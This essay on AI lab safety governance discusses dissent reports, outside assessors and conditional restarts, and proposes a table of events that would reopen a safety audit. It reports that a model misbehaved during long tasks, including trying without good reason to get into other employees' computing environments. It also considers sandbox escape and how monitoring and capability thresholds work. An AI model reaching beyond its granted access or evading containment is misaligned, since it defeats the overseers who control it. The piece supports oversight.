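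According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company, blames the culture of rushing from launch to launch rather than a missing rule. He wants AI labs to have backup systems like those that keep human errors from causing disasters at nuclear plants and busy airports. A safety case can't fix a lab's culture, but it can record signs of the problem. If three dissent reports in a row raise the same problem and the leaders approve all three runs, an auditor can ask the leaders why they did so.

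Outside assessors could help with this. OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, describes their work as complementing its safety cases. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages might well contain doubts that never reached the formal dissent report. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

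### Restarting with conditions

In a *conditional restart*, a developer resumes work within set limits, keeps searching for faults and decides in advance which events will reopen the audit. The NRC's order for Davis-Besse had the first two features, since it required the plant's operator to inspect for leaks again and admit outside assessors every year.

OpenAI used a simple version of this approach in the summer of 2026. According to its account at the time, it paused internal access to its model for long tasks, then restored limited access after adding monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions and giving users more control. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by putting the model back into situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of its misaligned actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

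In one of those missed cases, the model tried, for no good reason, to get into other employees' computing environments, but failed. The rating makes sense if severity means the damage done. The attempt is more worrying as evidence about what the model might do elsewhere, and a restart with few limits on access would have been hard to defend.

Limits are useful only if the developer can enforce them and people know when they end. OpenAI now reviews safety before employees can use a research model, and again before outside users can. During training, it relies most on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less sure of the model's alignment. The continued search for faults also needs its own budget, or other work will displace it. OpenAI protects this work by reserving computing power for red-teaming, which is now part of the safety cases used to decide whether training can proceed.

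The events that reopen the audit should be in writing before the restart, when nobody yet has a half-finished run to protect. A developer's list might look like this:

| Event | What stops | What the auditors repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The shutdown control fails a proof test | Every run that depends on it | Tests of the whole chain, from alert to stop |
| A new flaw appears in a service that models can reach | Runs with access to that service | The search for the same flaw elsewhere |
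| A model tries to cross a boundary and fails | That run, until someone has read the rollout | A lookback review for similar attempts |
| A model passes a set level of capability | Further training of that model | Red-teaming, with the new model as the attacker |

The last row is the hardest to put into practice. In a proposal from late 2026, OpenAI suggests that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a capability threshold. It would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

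OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at escaping a sandbox while its perplexity barely changed. The published values also come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders can't check. A direct test of hacking skill would be a better trigger for reopening an audit of containment, even if perplexity is a reasonable measure of general progress.

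Conditions also need a rule for lifting them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said what those safeguards would look like. Without a stated test, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI lifted the restriction because its safeguards had improved or because a competitor had released a better model. OpenAI could reduce this doubt by requiring a new safety case and dissent report before it loosens any of the limits, with the same vetoes as for starting a run.
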